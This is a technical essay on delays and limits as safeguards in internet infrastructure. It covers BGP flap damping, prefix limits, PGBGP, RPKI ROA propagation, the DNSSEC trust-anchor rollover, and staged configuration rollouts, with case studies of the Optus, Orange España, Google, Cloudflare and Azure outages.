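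More alternative paths usually meant more updates and so more suppression. An exception was a chain of networks all linked to one central network, where the problem grew up to seven networks and almost disappeared beyond twelve. The central network took longer to process its messages as it gained neighbours, and this delay happened to prevent the order of events that set off suppression. An operator would have been unlikely to predict this from the settings alone.

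It is harder to say how often damping did this on the live internet. Mao and colleagues searched one day of public BGP records from each of two collections for the pattern that exploration produces, at least four announcements with ever longer paths followed by a withdrawal. They found 8,533 cases in one collection and 6,828 in the other. Each case could have triggered suppression at a router with damping, but the records don't show how many did. Pei, Massey and Zhang reached a similar conclusion from their own simulations. They found that damping behaves as intended only when a route flaps persistently, and that after a few flaps it mostly prolongs convergence.

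The proposed repair, selective damping, would have stopped routers from counting changes as flapping when they all went in one direction. During exploration a neighbour announces steadily worse routes, whereas a faulty link alternates between good and bad. In simulation, selective damping removed the false suppressions, and routers needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a link that was flapping. But each sender would have had to state how much it preferred each route, and BGP doesn't carry that information between ASes.

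### The retreat from damping

RIPE, the forum for network operators in Europe, published recommended damping settings for routers because mismatched settings cause confusing faults. For example, if a provider's backup path has gentler damping than its main path, a brief failure can leave traffic on the backup long after the main path has recovered. Under the recommendations, routers would not suppress a route until at least its fourth change, but they could suppress routes to small address blocks for up to an hour.

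RIPE's members recognised the problem as soon as Mao and colleagues published. *Route Flap Damping*, a 2002 message to the routing working group, reported severe cases that July and noted that RIPE's own documents had described the effect, less clearly, since 1998. A talk at RIPE that year suggested a higher suppression threshold, but called for more work on how this would affect router load. In 2006, the working group advised providers not to use damping at all. Processors had become much faster since the 1990s, so the load that damping saved mattered less, and many operators switched it off.

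Damping later came back in a weaker form. RFC 7196, published in 2014, keeps the mechanism but raises the suppression threshold to at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. At Cisco's default of 2,000, a route withdrawn every two minutes is suppressed on its third withdrawal, and at 6,000 on its ninth. At 12,000 it is never suppressed, because decay holds its score to about 11,300. Exploration after a single failure rarely adds enough points to reach either new threshold.

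An operator who raises the suppression threshold to 12,000 may also have to raise the router's cap on the score for damping to work. Some routers cap the score to enforce the 60-minute limit on suppression, and with the default half-life and reuse threshold the cap is 750 × 2⁴, or 12,000. The score on such a router can reach the threshold but never exceed it, so the router never suppresses a route.

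In 2020 Gray and colleagues found that at least 9% of the ASes they measured used damping, although many engineers had assumed by the late 2010s that it had nearly disappeared. Gray's team announced and withdrew their own prefixes in regular bursts, looked in public records for paths on which the prefix came back late, and used statistical inference to work out which AS on each path was responsible. Most of the ASes that used damping still had the manufacturers' old default settings. Such settings can easily remain in use after the reasons for them have gone, because nobody has to decide to keep them. The false suppressions that Mao and colleagues described were therefore still possible 18 years later, despite two rounds of advice.

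### Maximum-prefix limits

Damping reacts to how often a route changes, so it does not protect against a neighbour that suddenly sends far too many stable routes. Mao and colleagues recall that some early routers ran out of memory when this happened. These routers closed the session with the neighbour, reopened it, received the same routes and ran out of memory again. Each cycle sent a wave of withdrawals and announcements to other networks.

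A maximum-prefix limit caps the number of prefixes that a router will accept from one neighbour. Rekhter lists procedures for such a limit among the additions to the previous standard. A router that reaches its limit can log a warning, discard further prefixes or close the session. Closing the session is drastic because it removes the legitimate routes as well as the excess. But the router can't identify which routes are wrong, and if it only discarded the later arrivals, the routes it kept would depend on chance. Many routers keep the session closed until an operator intervenes or a set time has passed, which prevents the cycle of failures that Mao and colleagues describe.

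Suppose a neighbour normally announces 1,000 prefixes and the limit is 1,500. If the neighbour leaks 20,000 routes by mistake, the session closes soon after the first 500 excess prefixes arrive, without anyone having to notice the leak. A tight limit on Cloudflare's sessions in Miami might have contained the January 2026 leak, but it would also have dropped Cloudflare's legitimate routes there. Operators also have to raise the limit as the neighbour grows. At 5% growth a month, the neighbour will reach 1,500 prefixes within nine months, and the router will then disconnect it even though there has been no leak.

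### The Optus outage

At about 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, lost mobile, fixed-line and internet services nationwide. The outage affected about ten million customers and lasted most of the day.

Optus explained the cause in a submission to a Senate inquiry later that month. Its parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software at one of its North American internet exchanges when Optus's network received changed routing information from another Singtel router. The changes passed through several layers of the network and exceeded preset limits on about 90 routers that connect customers' services to the core. Those routers then disconnected from the core to avoid overload. The limits were default settings from the manufacturer, Cisco. Optus called them safety limits, and its description fits a maximum-prefix limit.

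Both companies denied that the upgrade was the root cause. Their position was reasonable, because maintenance at an exchange regularly changes the routes that other networks receive, and a national network should be able to withstand it. The weakness was that each router disconnected itself when it exceeded its cap on routes, with no limit on how many routers could do so. Disconnecting one overloaded router is sensible because others can usually carry its traffic. But about 90 routers had the same kind of cap and received the same flood of routes, so they all disconnected themselves and left none to carry the traffic.

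Recovery was slow because the routers had cut themselves off, so engineers couldn't repair all of them remotely and had to travel to some sites to reconnect or restart them. An Optus executive told the Senate inquiry that the company had no plan for an outage on that scale because it had not expected one. In terms of the earlier model, a limit that acts within seconds had led to a recovery time R of many hours.

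The official review, led by Richard Bean for the Australian government and published in April 2024, dealt mainly with emergency calls. A mobile phone that finds no signal from its own company can normally make an emergency call through another company's network. However, some Optus base stations kept transmitting after losing contact with the core, so nearby phones could stay attached to a network that could not connect the call. Automatic disconnection had done great harm in the core, but the review recommended that base stations stop transmitting when they lose contact with it. Australia's communications regulator later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency number during the outage, and Optus paid more than 12 million Australian dollars in penalties.

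### Stability is not resistance to hijacking

A hijacker can easily avoid all of these limits because they respond to repetition and volume, which a hijack doesn't need. One announcement of somebody else's prefix, left in place, may be enough.

The advertisement interval doesn't delay the first update about a prefix if the router keeps a separate timer for each prefix. Labovitz and colleagues found that at least one widely used router kept one timer per neighbour, so an unrelated earlier update could delay a new route. Even if a false route waited the full 30 seconds at each of five networks in a row, it would cross them all in two and a half minutes, while Cloudflare's engineers needed at least 15 minutes to stop their own leak in Miami. An interval long enough to help them would have made ordinary failures on the internet last far longer.

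The interval may even favour the attacker, because a hijacked prefix spreads as a new route, while its removal spreads as a withdrawal and triggers path exploration. Labovitz and colleagues found that routing took much longer to settle after a failure than after a new route was announced. Their measurements are more than two decades old and involved no hijacks, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to an attack today. But the asymmetry comes from how BGP works, so a false route can reach other networks faster than they can remove it.

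A single stable announcement collects too few penalty points for damping to suppress it, but damping can harm the victim of an attack. If someone interrupted a network's link three times in four minutes, routers with Cisco's old defaults would suppress the route for another 28 minutes, even if the link then stayed up. A victim who repeatedly withdraws and re-announces prefixes while trying to undo a hijack also collects penalty points.

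Maximum-prefix limits offer somewhat more protection, because they stop a leak of thousands of routes, whether accidental or deliberate. They don't stop a neighbour that normally sends 1,000 prefixes from adding one that belongs to a bank. If exceeding the limit closes the session, anyone who can add enough routes to a neighbour's announcements can disconnect that neighbour.

To resist a hijack, a router needs evidence about whether the announcement is legitimate, such as a ROA or a record of which AS has announced the prefix before. A delay can help if it applies only to unfamiliar routes and lasts long enough for someone to investigate them, probably hours rather than seconds.

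## Waiting before trusting a new route or key

*Pretty Good BGP* (Karlin, Forrest and Rexford, 2006) proposed a delay of this kind. A router running the system, PGBGP, keeps using familiar routes for a day after an unfamiliar one appears, which gives people time to check whether the new route is genuine. The system needs no signatures or changes to BGP, so a network can adopt it alone.

### How a router recognises an unfamiliar origin

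The origin of a route is the AS that first announced it. A PGBGP router keeps a list of the origins it has seen for each prefix over the past ten days. If an announcement gives a known prefix a new origin, the router marks the route as suspicious for 24 hours, unless one of the listed origins is also on the path. During that time, it uses the suspicious route only if it has no other route to the prefix.

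Suppose AS 100 has announced a bank's prefix for months, and at noon on Monday AS 200 announces it too. An ordinary router may switch to AS 200 immediately, perhaps because the path is shorter. A PGBGP router stays with AS 100 until noon on Tuesday, then chooses between the two in the usual way. Customers can still reach the bank during the delay because the old route works, so the delay does little harm if AS 200 turns out to be the bank's legitimate second provider.

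More specific prefixes are harder to deal with. A router always sends a packet along the most specific prefix that matches its destination, so an attacker who announces half of the bank's block attracts the traffic for that half, whatever the path length. The router has no older route for the half-block, so PGBGP keeps the new prefix out of the routing table for a day and sends the packets along the route for the whole block. Where possible, it picks a neighbour that hasn't announced the suspicious half, since a neighbour that has accepted the false route would divert the packets anyway.

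Karlin and colleagues chose 24 hours partly because an earlier study had found that about 45% of new origins and prefixes disappear within a day. They also thought a day was a reasonable time for an operator to analyse and fix a routing problem. They called the ten-day memory "somewhat arbitrary". A longer memory helped little, and a shorter one produced more false alarms because some prefixes have a second legitimate origin that goes unseen for days.

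Many legitimate changes take effect without delay. When a network changes provider, routers accept the new provider's route as soon as the old provider withdraws its own. They also immediately use a backup route that appears after the main one has failed, because they have no other route. They accept a prefix in address space that nobody was announcing just as quickly, since it can't take traffic from anyone. An owner can split its block into smaller prefixes without delay because its AS is on the path, so the victim of a hijack can still recover traffic by announcing more specific prefixes.

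The full wait applies when a customer takes on a second provider and both providers announce a small piece of the first provider's address block. Traffic still follows the route for the larger block, but the second connection carries little of it for a day or more. Karlin and colleagues recommend regularly announcing backup routes with an artificially long path, so that routers have already recorded them by the time they are needed.

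### What the simulations found

Karlin and colleagues tested the idea by simulating hijacks on a map of 18,943 ASes inferred from public BGP records. They ran 500 attacks for each setting, placing the attacker and the victim at random. The table shows the share of ASes that sent their traffic to the attacker on the first day.

| ASes running PGBGP | Hijack of a whole prefix | Hijack of a more specific prefix |
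|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | 100% |
| The 62 with the most peers | under 3% | about 15% |
| All | under 1% | under 1% |

Sixty-two large networks could protect most of the others by not passing the false route on to their customers. If the adopters were chosen at random instead, it would take three-quarters of all networks to protect as many from a whole-prefix hijack.

Another result shows why detecting a hijack isn't enough. Without PGBGP, nearly 40% of ASes received no route to the real origin, because a BGP router passes on only the route it has chosen and all their neighbours had chosen the false one. Even if an alarm had alerted these networks to the hijack, they would have had no correct route to switch to.

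The waits also add up from one AS to the next, because each AS starts its own 24-hour wait when it first receives a route and might not announce the route to its neighbours until it begins using it. With PGBGP everywhere, an unchallenged hijack took about five days to spread fully. A legitimate new route that competes with an old one would take as long.

Simulations that place attackers at random somewhat overstate PGBGP's protection, because an attacker who controls the victim's only provider can block the genuine route and leave PGBGP no better one to choose. Attackers can also take the victim's own announcement offline and replace it, or forge a path that ends at the genuine origin. Karlin, Forrest and Rexford (2008), in *Autonomous security for autonomous systems*, countered many forged paths by also treating unfamiliar links between ASes as suspicious. In their simulations, adoption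 by the 125 largest ASes limited randomly placed attacks to between 0.07% and 2% of networks, depending on the type of attack. The original version of PGBGP would have missed the Miami leak, as would a ROA check.

If an attacker's false origin goes unnoticed for a day, it counts as familiar. The 2006 proposal therefore included an alert registry that e-mails the operators of both the old and the new origin, who are most likely to know whether a change is genuine. For four of the largest networks, the registry produced an average of only 1.1 alerts a day in early May 2006.

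The alert registry went into service, and Karlin, Forrest and Rexford (2007) presented the system to North American network operators in *BGP protection without global cooperation*. But there seems to be no public record of any network using PGBGP to choose routes on live routers. One reason may be that a few dozen large providers would have had to do the work, while most of the protection would have gone to other networks.

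### From a signed record to traffic

ROAs did come into wide use, and they also take effect only after a delay, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. A network that checks ROAs classifies a route as valid if a ROA matches it, unknown if no ROA covers its addresses, and invalid if ROAs cover its addresses but none matches. Such networks usually accept valid and unknown routes and drop invalid ones.

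*RPKI Time-of-Flight* (Fontugne, Phokeer and colleagues, 2023) measured the delays at all five regional internet registries, the bodies that allocate addresses and issue most ROAs. Every day for eleven months, the researchers created a ROA for each test prefix and deleted it hours later. A second, permanent ROA named the wrong AS, so the prefix became invalid whenever the correct ROA was missing.

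RIPE NCC, the registry that serves Europe and the Middle East, typically signed a new ROA within a minute of the request and published it after about 4 minutes. Other networks run relying-party software, which downloads ROAs from all the registries and checks their signatures. A typical program had the new ROA after about 14 minutes. Waiting for the next scheduled download took up about half of the ten minutes between publication and checking. The program then passed the result to the network's routers, and the route appeared in BGP after 18 minutes. Traffic moved at roughly the same time.

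The table gives median times in minutes from the request, for IPv4 prefixes.

| Registry | New ROA published | Route appears | Route disappears after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC (Africa) | 3 | 15 | 34 |
| APNIC (Asia-Pacific) | 14 | 26 | 51 |
| ARIN (North America) | 8 | 28 | 45 |
| RIPE NCC | 4 | 18 | 41 |

APNIC was slower because it processed requests in batches every 20 minutes. ARIN's figures for new ROAs date from after April 2022, when it worked around a fault that Fontugne and colleagues had reported. ARIN meant each ROA to take effect from midnight, but a time-zone error moved the start to 04:00 or 05:00 UTC, so a ROA requested just after midnight UTC could wait up to five hours for publication. ARIN said the fault had existed since its RPKI service began. LACNIC, the Latin American registry, had a similar fault. The experiment was unusually exposed to the problem because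 it created all its ROAs between midnight and 06:00 UTC. An operator who worked American office hours might never have noticed it.

Delays also varied by receiving network. For a new RIPE NCC ROA, the middle 80% of delays ran from 12 to 32 minutes at NTT, a large international carrier, and from 7 to 47 minutes at Sprint. Sprint had faster software but downloaded less often.

*Unpacking the Bottlenecks in Relying Party Software Synchronization Delays*, by Sediqi, Stucchi and colleagues, summarises their 2025 study of the download step. Some address holders run their own ROA servers instead of using the registry's. Under one registry, a few of these servers supplied 7% of the data but caused more than 90% of the delay. Distance also mattered, since each extra 100 milliseconds of round-trip time to a server could add up to 25 seconds to a full download. One of the two programs they tested took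 as long as 500 seconds when it started with no stored data.

### Why deletion takes longer

Registries published deletions, and relying-party software picked them up, about as quickly as creations. The extra time for deletions came afterward, because a prefix becomes reachable as soon as one of its providers accepts the route but stays reachable until the last provider drops it. Path exploration prolongs the removal further, as it does with ordinary withdrawals.

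Backup equipment adds to the difference. Many networks run several copies of the relying-party software, each with its own download schedule, and a router treats a route as valid if any copy has a matching ROA. A new ROA therefore takes effect once the first copy receives it, while a deleted one stays in effect until the last copy discards it. At Sprint, a software bug sometimes kept deleted ROAs in effect for more than 100 minutes.

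Männel, de Kock and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Propagation Time of RPKI Validity Changes on the Dataplane*, found the same pattern in real changes by other operators. From November 2025 to January 2026 they watched RIPE NCC's repository, and after each change they sent test packets towards the affected prefix from more than 300 places, every three minutes for an hour. When a prefix stopped being invalid, half of these places could reach it after a median of 12 minutes if the prefix had one provider and 9 minutes if it had several. When a prefix became invalid, half had lost it after 30 minutes with one provider and 42 with several. Extra providers thus speed up a route's appearance and slow its removal, as the explanation above predicts. They measured from publication rather than from the request, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2022. The one-hour limit also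 excludes the slowest cases.

This is awkward for an operator who creates a ROA to stop a hijack in progress. Männel and colleagues point out that a hijack of Amazon's Route 53 service lasted almost two hours, and that in a hijack of that length, many networks would still follow the false route for much of the time after a new ROA was created. They recommend creating ROAs in advance and downloading them at least every ten minutes.

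### The argument over an hour

*Timing Parameters in the RPKI based Route Origin Validation Supply Chain* (Bush, Borkenhagen and colleagues, 2022), a draft from an internet standards group, proposes limits on the delay. Routers everywhere should respond within an hour of a ROA's publication, or two hours at worst. Relying-party software should download at least hourly. It should wait at least 30 minutes between downloads with the older download method, to avoid overloading the servers, but can wait as little as ten minutes with the newer method, or one minute with proper caching. Operators should create the ROA about three hours before announcing a new route.

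A three-hour wait is easy to allow for in planned work but much too long for the victim of a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. The victim may hire a specialist company that announces the victim's prefix from its own AS, filters out the flood and forwards the rest. If the victim's ROA names only the victim's AS, the company's announcement is invalid, and many networks drop it until a new ROA reaches them.

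In *draft-ymbk-rpki-rov-timing-00.txt*, a mailing-list exchange with Bush about an early version of the draft, Bruijnzeels (2020) proposed advising operators to create ROAs before planned changes. Bush replied that the draft's designers had discussed this many times, and that according to the specialists, most customers "come running in the door in panic" and had never thought of planning ahead. He had some sympathy for the proposal, but thought the draft could do little except try to shorten propagation and tell people to create their ROAs early. Bruijnzeels added that in an emergency, operators announce the route first, and networks may drop it until the ROA reaches them.

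Neither of them said how many minutes would be acceptable. A victim who is already offline presumably wants the shortest delay possible, and the medians of 15 to 28 minutes that Fontugne and colleagues measured are far shorter than the draft's limit of one or two hours. A customer can avoid waiting during an attack by authorising the specialist beforehand. But that permission stays in place, so a mistake or a break-in at the specialist could divert the customer's traffic with a route that passes every ROA check.

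### The Orange España attack

On 3 January 2024, an intruder used false ROAs to take much of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, off the internet for several hours. APNIC Blog's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reconstructs the day from archived ROAs and traffic records.

The intruder, whom Paganini (2024) identifies only by the nickname Snow, logged in to Orange's account at RIPE NCC, through which Orange could create ROAs. The password was "ripeadmin", and the account didn't require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. According to Dark Reading, the security company Hudson Rock reported that password-stealing malware had infected an Orange employee's computer in September 2023, and the password ended up in a public collection of stolen credentials.

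Changes to Orange's ROAs began at 09:28 UTC. At 09:42 a new ROA covered a block of 65,536 addresses and correctly named Orange's AS. But a ROA can limit how specific an announcement may be, and this one allowed only the whole block. Orange was also announcing the block in smaller pieces, which all became invalid. Minutes later, someone, presumably the intruder, published ROAs for the pieces. By then most of the pieces had lost only part of their reach, because the faulty ROA hadn't spread to every network. In this case, the ordinary propagation delay limited the harm from a mistake that somebody quickly corrected. The new ROAs missed one piece, whose reach fell over the next four hours to as little as 20% of the networks that supplied data.

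The intruder then published four ROAs that named an AS unrelated to the routes. Three had little or no lasting effect, because the intruder had also published correct ROAs for the same prefixes, and a route is valid if it matches any one ROA. The fourth left another block of 65,536 addresses invalid.

The main damage began at about 14:20, with four more false ROAs. Two of them covered roughly a million addresses each and made over a thousand of Orange's routes invalid. Orange had apparently never used the account to create a ROA before that day, so most of these routes had been unknown, and networks that checked ROAs had accepted them until they became invalid and were rejected. The number of Orange routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400, and incoming traffic dropped sharply.

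Networks that didn't check ROAs kept carrying Orange's traffic, so the damage depended on how many networks checked them. By 2024, an invalid route typically reached at most half as many networks as a valid one. On the day of the attack, Deutsche Telekom told the networks connected to it that it would start dropping invalid routes too.

*Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024) gives slightly different times. In one version of its timeline, the intruder signed the most damaging ROAs at about 13:50, and Orange's traffic suffered badly from 14:30. This 40-minute gap fits the measured delays better than an immediate outage would.

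RIPE NCC restored Orange's access to the account, and shortly before 18:00 UTC Orange's engineers began publishing correct ROAs. Traffic recovered, but the hurried repair allowed only the large blocks, not the smaller prefixes within them. The next day, more than a thousand routes were still invalid, though their addresses remained reachable through the larger blocks. Orange corrected this on 8 January by allowing prefixes as small as 256 addresses. According to The Record, Orange said the intruder hadn't obtained any customer data.

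Cartwright-Cox observed that Orange's prefixes took longer to come back than to disappear, the opposite of what the measurements suggest. This may be partly because networks run duplicate copies of the relying-party software. A false ROA can make a previously unknown route invalid as soon as the fastest copy receives it, and if the victim only deletes the ROA, the route stays invalid until the slowest copy discards it. The victim recovers sooner by also publishing a correct ROA, which takes effect as soon as the first copy receives it. Other networks can also override bad data locally with a file that makes their software ignore particular ROAs or add others. Cartwright-Cox recommends this for urgent cases, but each network has to do it separately.

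### Would a delay with notice have helped?

If RIPE NCC had held every ROA change for 24 hours and e-mailed the account holder immediately, Orange would have had its first warning at 09:28, almost five hours before the outage. Once the outage began, Orange's engineers took about 3 hours and 40 minutes to regain control and start repairs, so a four-hour hold would have been enough only if they had reacted to an e-mail as quickly as they did to losing much of their traffic. With a 24-hour hold, somebody would much more likely have read the message and asked RIPE NCC to cancel the changes.

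The notice would have had to reach someone other than the intruder, who might have changed the contact address or read the mail on the infected computer. RIPE NCC (2024) later found 870 accounts with publicly exposed passwords. It also asked the holders of 270 accounts whether recent changes to their e-mail addresses were genuine. Users can no longer change the e-mail address on an account.

Notice of a change is less useful if the change takes effect without a wait. A message in the mailing-list thread *The NL portion of RPKI unreachable IP space* says RIPE NCC's website already offered an optional daily e-mail about routes that had become invalid. An outage can start and end between two of these e-mails. Even a late notice has some value for accidents, which can go unnoticed for longer. In *ACSP Suggestion 2022.24*, Kumar (2022) asked ARIN to notify holders when it deleted ROAs after an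 address transfer.

However, holding every change for a day would also delay urgent ones. A customer of a denial-of-service protection firm would have to wait a day for a new authorisation, as would a hijack victim who wanted to make the hijacker's route invalid. If a false ROA got through despite the hold, correcting it would take a day too, so Orange's outage would have lasted more than 24 hours instead of under four.

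A registry could avoid most of these problems by borrowing from PGBGP and holding a change only if it would invalidate a route whose origin has announced the prefix for some time. That rule would have held the false ROAs at 14:20 and the faulty one at 09:42. Orange's repairs would have passed immediately because they made routes valid. A hijack victim's ROA would also pass, since the hijacker's route is new, as would an authorisation for a specialist if the customer's own AS kept its ROA. Few changes would have to wait. Of the 24,886 changes that Männel and colleagues recorded in three months, 1,493 moved a route into or out of the invalid group. That is about 16 a day across RIPE NCC's whole region, and some of them were repairs.

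The narrower rule would not stop an intruder from adding a ROA for an AS they control and then hijacking the prefix with a valid route, because this would make no other route invalid. To prevent this, the registry would have to hold every ROA that names an unfamiliar AS, which would again delay the specialists in an emergency unless their customers had authorised them beforehand.

RIPE NCC chose a simpler remedy and required two-factor authentication for all accounts. This would probably have stopped an intruder who had only a password, with almost no inconvenience to anyone else. A hold would still help against a dishonest employee or an intruder who takes over a session after login.

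### Thirty days for a new key

The internet's most clearly specified waiting period protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, checks these signatures in a chain that begins with a public key it already trusts, called its trust anchor. Operators must occasionally replace that key on a very large number of resolvers they don't control.

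*Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) describes how a resolver can learn a new key when the owner publishes it in a list signed with a key the resolver already trusts. Without a delay before the resolver trusts the new key, a thief who had stolen a trusted key could use it to add a key of their own. Resolvers would still trust the thief's key even if the owner revoked the stolen one the next day.

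A resolver must therefore wait 30 days, or longer if the list has a longer lifetime. The timer starts when the resolver first sees the new key in a validly signed list. The resolver has to start again if it later receives a validly signed list without the key, and it also stops the process if the owner revokes every key used to validate the new one. After the wait, the resolver must fetch the list once more and find the key still there before trusting it.

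Revoking a key is immediate and permanent, and requires a signature from that key, so a thief can revoke the stolen key but not the owner's others. Recovery requires a trusted key that hasn't been stolen, so the owner should keep a spare somewhere safe. A new key takes a month to gain trust, whereas a ROA takes effect quickly after it is created but lingers after it is deleted.

The resolver can't tell who made a new key by examining it, because every key looks random, so it checks whether the key stays in the owner's published list for a month. If the key came from a thief, the real owner will still be publishing a list without it, and receiving a single copy of that list resets the timer. The thief therefore has to control what the resolver receives for the whole month. The wait also gives the owner, who knows which keys are genuine, time to notice the theft and revoke the stolen key.

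StJohns admits that the method doesn't fully solve the problem, because a determined thief who can intercept all of one resolver's lookups can hide the genuine list from it. Doing this to resolvers all over the world would be much harder, so the delay mainly prevents one stolen key from compromising everyone.

An attacker can also exploit the reset rule by sending a resolver old but validly signed lists that don't contain the new key, which makes the resolver restart its timer. Hardaker warns that an owner who publishes a new key and waits only 30 days before relying on it may leave some resolvers without any usable key until an administrator intervenes. Even without an attack, 30 days can be too short, because the rules let a resolver check as rarely as every 15 days. It might first see the key on day 15. Its timer would then end on day 45, and its final check could come as late as day 60.

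ICANN, the organisation that manages the top of the DNS, allows far more time. It published its latest root key on 11 January 2025 and first signed with it on 11 October 2026, 21 months later. ICANN (2026) explains that early publication gives operators time to update their systems and check that automatic acceptance works. Automatic acceptance can fail when a resolver loses its record of the new key during a move or upgrade, as Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* points out, and some operators still install the key by hand.

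The long wait also lets ICANN find out whether resolvers are ready. ICANN had planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers had recently begun to report which keys they trusted, and that a number of them seemed to have only the old one. Although the reports came from a small group and sometimes contradicted each other, ICANN postponed the change for a year while staff contacted software developers who had left the new key out of their programs and operators who weren't yet using it. The replacement in October 2018 caused only a few disruptions.

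Postponing the change did little harm in 2017 because the old key still worked and nobody had stolen it. If someone had stolen it, ICANN would have had to weigh every week of preparation against the damage the thief could do in the meantime.

The 2026 replacement went ahead on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN has received reports of effects on some systems and is assessing them. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Until then, resolvers that trust both keys would accept signatures from either, so ICANN could presumably return to the old key if the effects proved serious.

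## Staged release in cloud and edge networks

A cloud company runs all the servers that use its settings, so it can try a change on a few of them before sending it to the rest. ICANN couldn't do this with its new key because it doesn't run the resolvers that have to accept it, so it could only publish the key early and wait for reports. In 2025 Google and Cloudflare released software in stages but sent some settings everywhere at once, and each had a worldwide outage as a result. Microsoft also had a worldwide outage, even though it released its customers' settings in stages.

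### How a staged rollout works

The rollout system first collects the edited settings into a single version, so that every server gets the same settings and can later return to the same earlier version. It then sends that version to a small first group of servers, often called the canary. Operators usually pick a group where a failure would do little harm.

The system then waits for the bake time while monitors compare the group's errors and response times with fixed limits. If the group stays within them, the system sends the package to a larger group and waits again. Otherwise, it stops and restores the last known good on the servers that have changed. Once every group has passed, the new version becomes the last known good. Microsoft's Azure Front Door works roughly like this. Tiwari and colleagues add that the check at each stage also covers the groups from earlier stages, which can catch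 a fault that appears late.

How far a fault spreads depends on how long it takes to appear compared with the bake time, which is the wait at each stage of a rollout. Suppose a rollout goes to 1% of servers, then 10%, then 50%, then all of them, with a bake time of two minutes. A fault that appears one minute after a server loads the change stops the rollout at 1%. A fault that takes five minutes reaches half the servers, because the third group received the change at minute four. A fault that takes seven minutes reaches all of them, having passed every health check on the way. A bake time of 15 minutes would keep all three faults to 1% of servers, but a good change would then take 45 minutes to get to the last group. In general, if a fault takes d minutes to appear and the bake time is b minutes, it reaches d/b groups, rounded down, plus one.

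The first group also has to handle enough requests for a bad change to be detectable. If one request in 1,000 normally fails and a bad change doubles that, a group that handles 1,000 requests during the bake time will have about two failures instead of one, which could easily be chance. A group that handles 100,000 requests will have about 200 instead of 100.

Operators release some kinds of change more slowly than others. At Azure Front Door, new software takes two to three weeks to reach every site. Shared security data, such as lists of suspicious addresses, goes out daily in stages, with a bake time of more than 12 hours. Before the October 2025 outages, changes that customers made to their own settings went through all the stages in 5 to 10 minutes, which Tiwari and colleagues describe as the norm across the industry. Faults therefore had at most a few minutes to appear at each stage.

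### Settings that went everywhere at once

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began with software that had gone through a staged rollout. On 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota, releasing it one region at a time. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page on which Ventrata, a Google customer, reprinted Google's incident report, explains that nobody noticed the new code was faulty because it ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and there was none during the rollout.

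At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Google attributes this speed to the "global nature of quota management" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Service Control crashed in each region when it read the policy, then restarted, read it again and crashed again. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty feature after 40 minutes. In one large region, full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all had to read, so engineers had to slow the restarts.

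The faulty code had been deployed for two weeks by then, but it had not run, so the bake time had not tested it. Google has promised to roll out such data incrementally in future, even when there are business reasons for having it everywhere at once.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 also started with a gradual change. One of its products scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file of traits to check. A program rebuilt this file from a database every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, because attackers change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's access permissions, and the change spread through the database one part at a time. On the parts that had changed, the program's query returned duplicate rows. The list grew from about 60 traits to more than 200, which exceeded the limit of the software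 on Cloudflare's servers. The newer version of that software crashed. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

Each time the program rebuilt the file, it might query a part of the database that had changed or one that hadn't, so the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too. An automated test had detected the trouble at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but nobody stopped the file until 14:24, nearly three hours later.

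Cloudflare had staged the database change but not the file that the database produced. If the file had gone to a few servers first, those servers would have failed while the rest kept working, and the difference would have pointed to the file. A staged rollout can shorten detection time as well as lengthen propagation time, because engineers can see which change to suspect. This partly offsets the weaker signal that a slow rollout gives to alarms.

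A file that changes every five minutes is awkward to release in stages. If each version took 20 minutes to reach all servers, four versions would be spreading at any moment, and the monitoring system would have to track which version each server had.

### Azure Front Door on 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door's failure on 29 October 2025 is more worrying because the change went through a staged rollout and passed every health check. InfoQ (2025) reported a disruption of nearly nine hours that affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites. Microsoft first described the cause as "an inadvertent tenant configuration change", a tenant being a customer. In December, Tiwari and colleagues explained that a particular sequence of customer changes, handled by two different versions of the control-plane software, had produced settings that were incompatible with the servers.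 The servers also had a bug in how they discarded old settings.

Each server has a master process, which loads new settings, and several workers, which handle visitors' traffic. When a new version arrives, the master loads it and passes it to the workers. New requests use the new version, while requests already in progress finish with the old one. Once the workers had switched, the server reported success to the rollout system. The master cleared the old version from memory only after that report. It kept count of what was still in use so that it wouldn't delete anything too soon, but the counting had a bug.

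As a result, servers in every group reported success, and the rollout system continued after each report. The settings reached all the sites, and the system saved them as the last known good version. The masters then crashed when they reached the clean-up. Each crash took down the rest of the data plane on that server, and every application that used Azure Front Door was affected.

In the example above, the rollout finished before the fault appeared. A longer bake time would have helped only if the first servers had crashed before the last ones received the change.

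Automatic rollback did not help, because it would have restored the same faulty settings. The system counted any version that had completed a rollout as good, and the faulty version had completed one. A safer rule would require a version to run in full use for a period, perhaps several hours, before it could replace the last known good version. Keeping more than one old version also helps, and Microsoft's engineers can now return to any earlier version with a single click.

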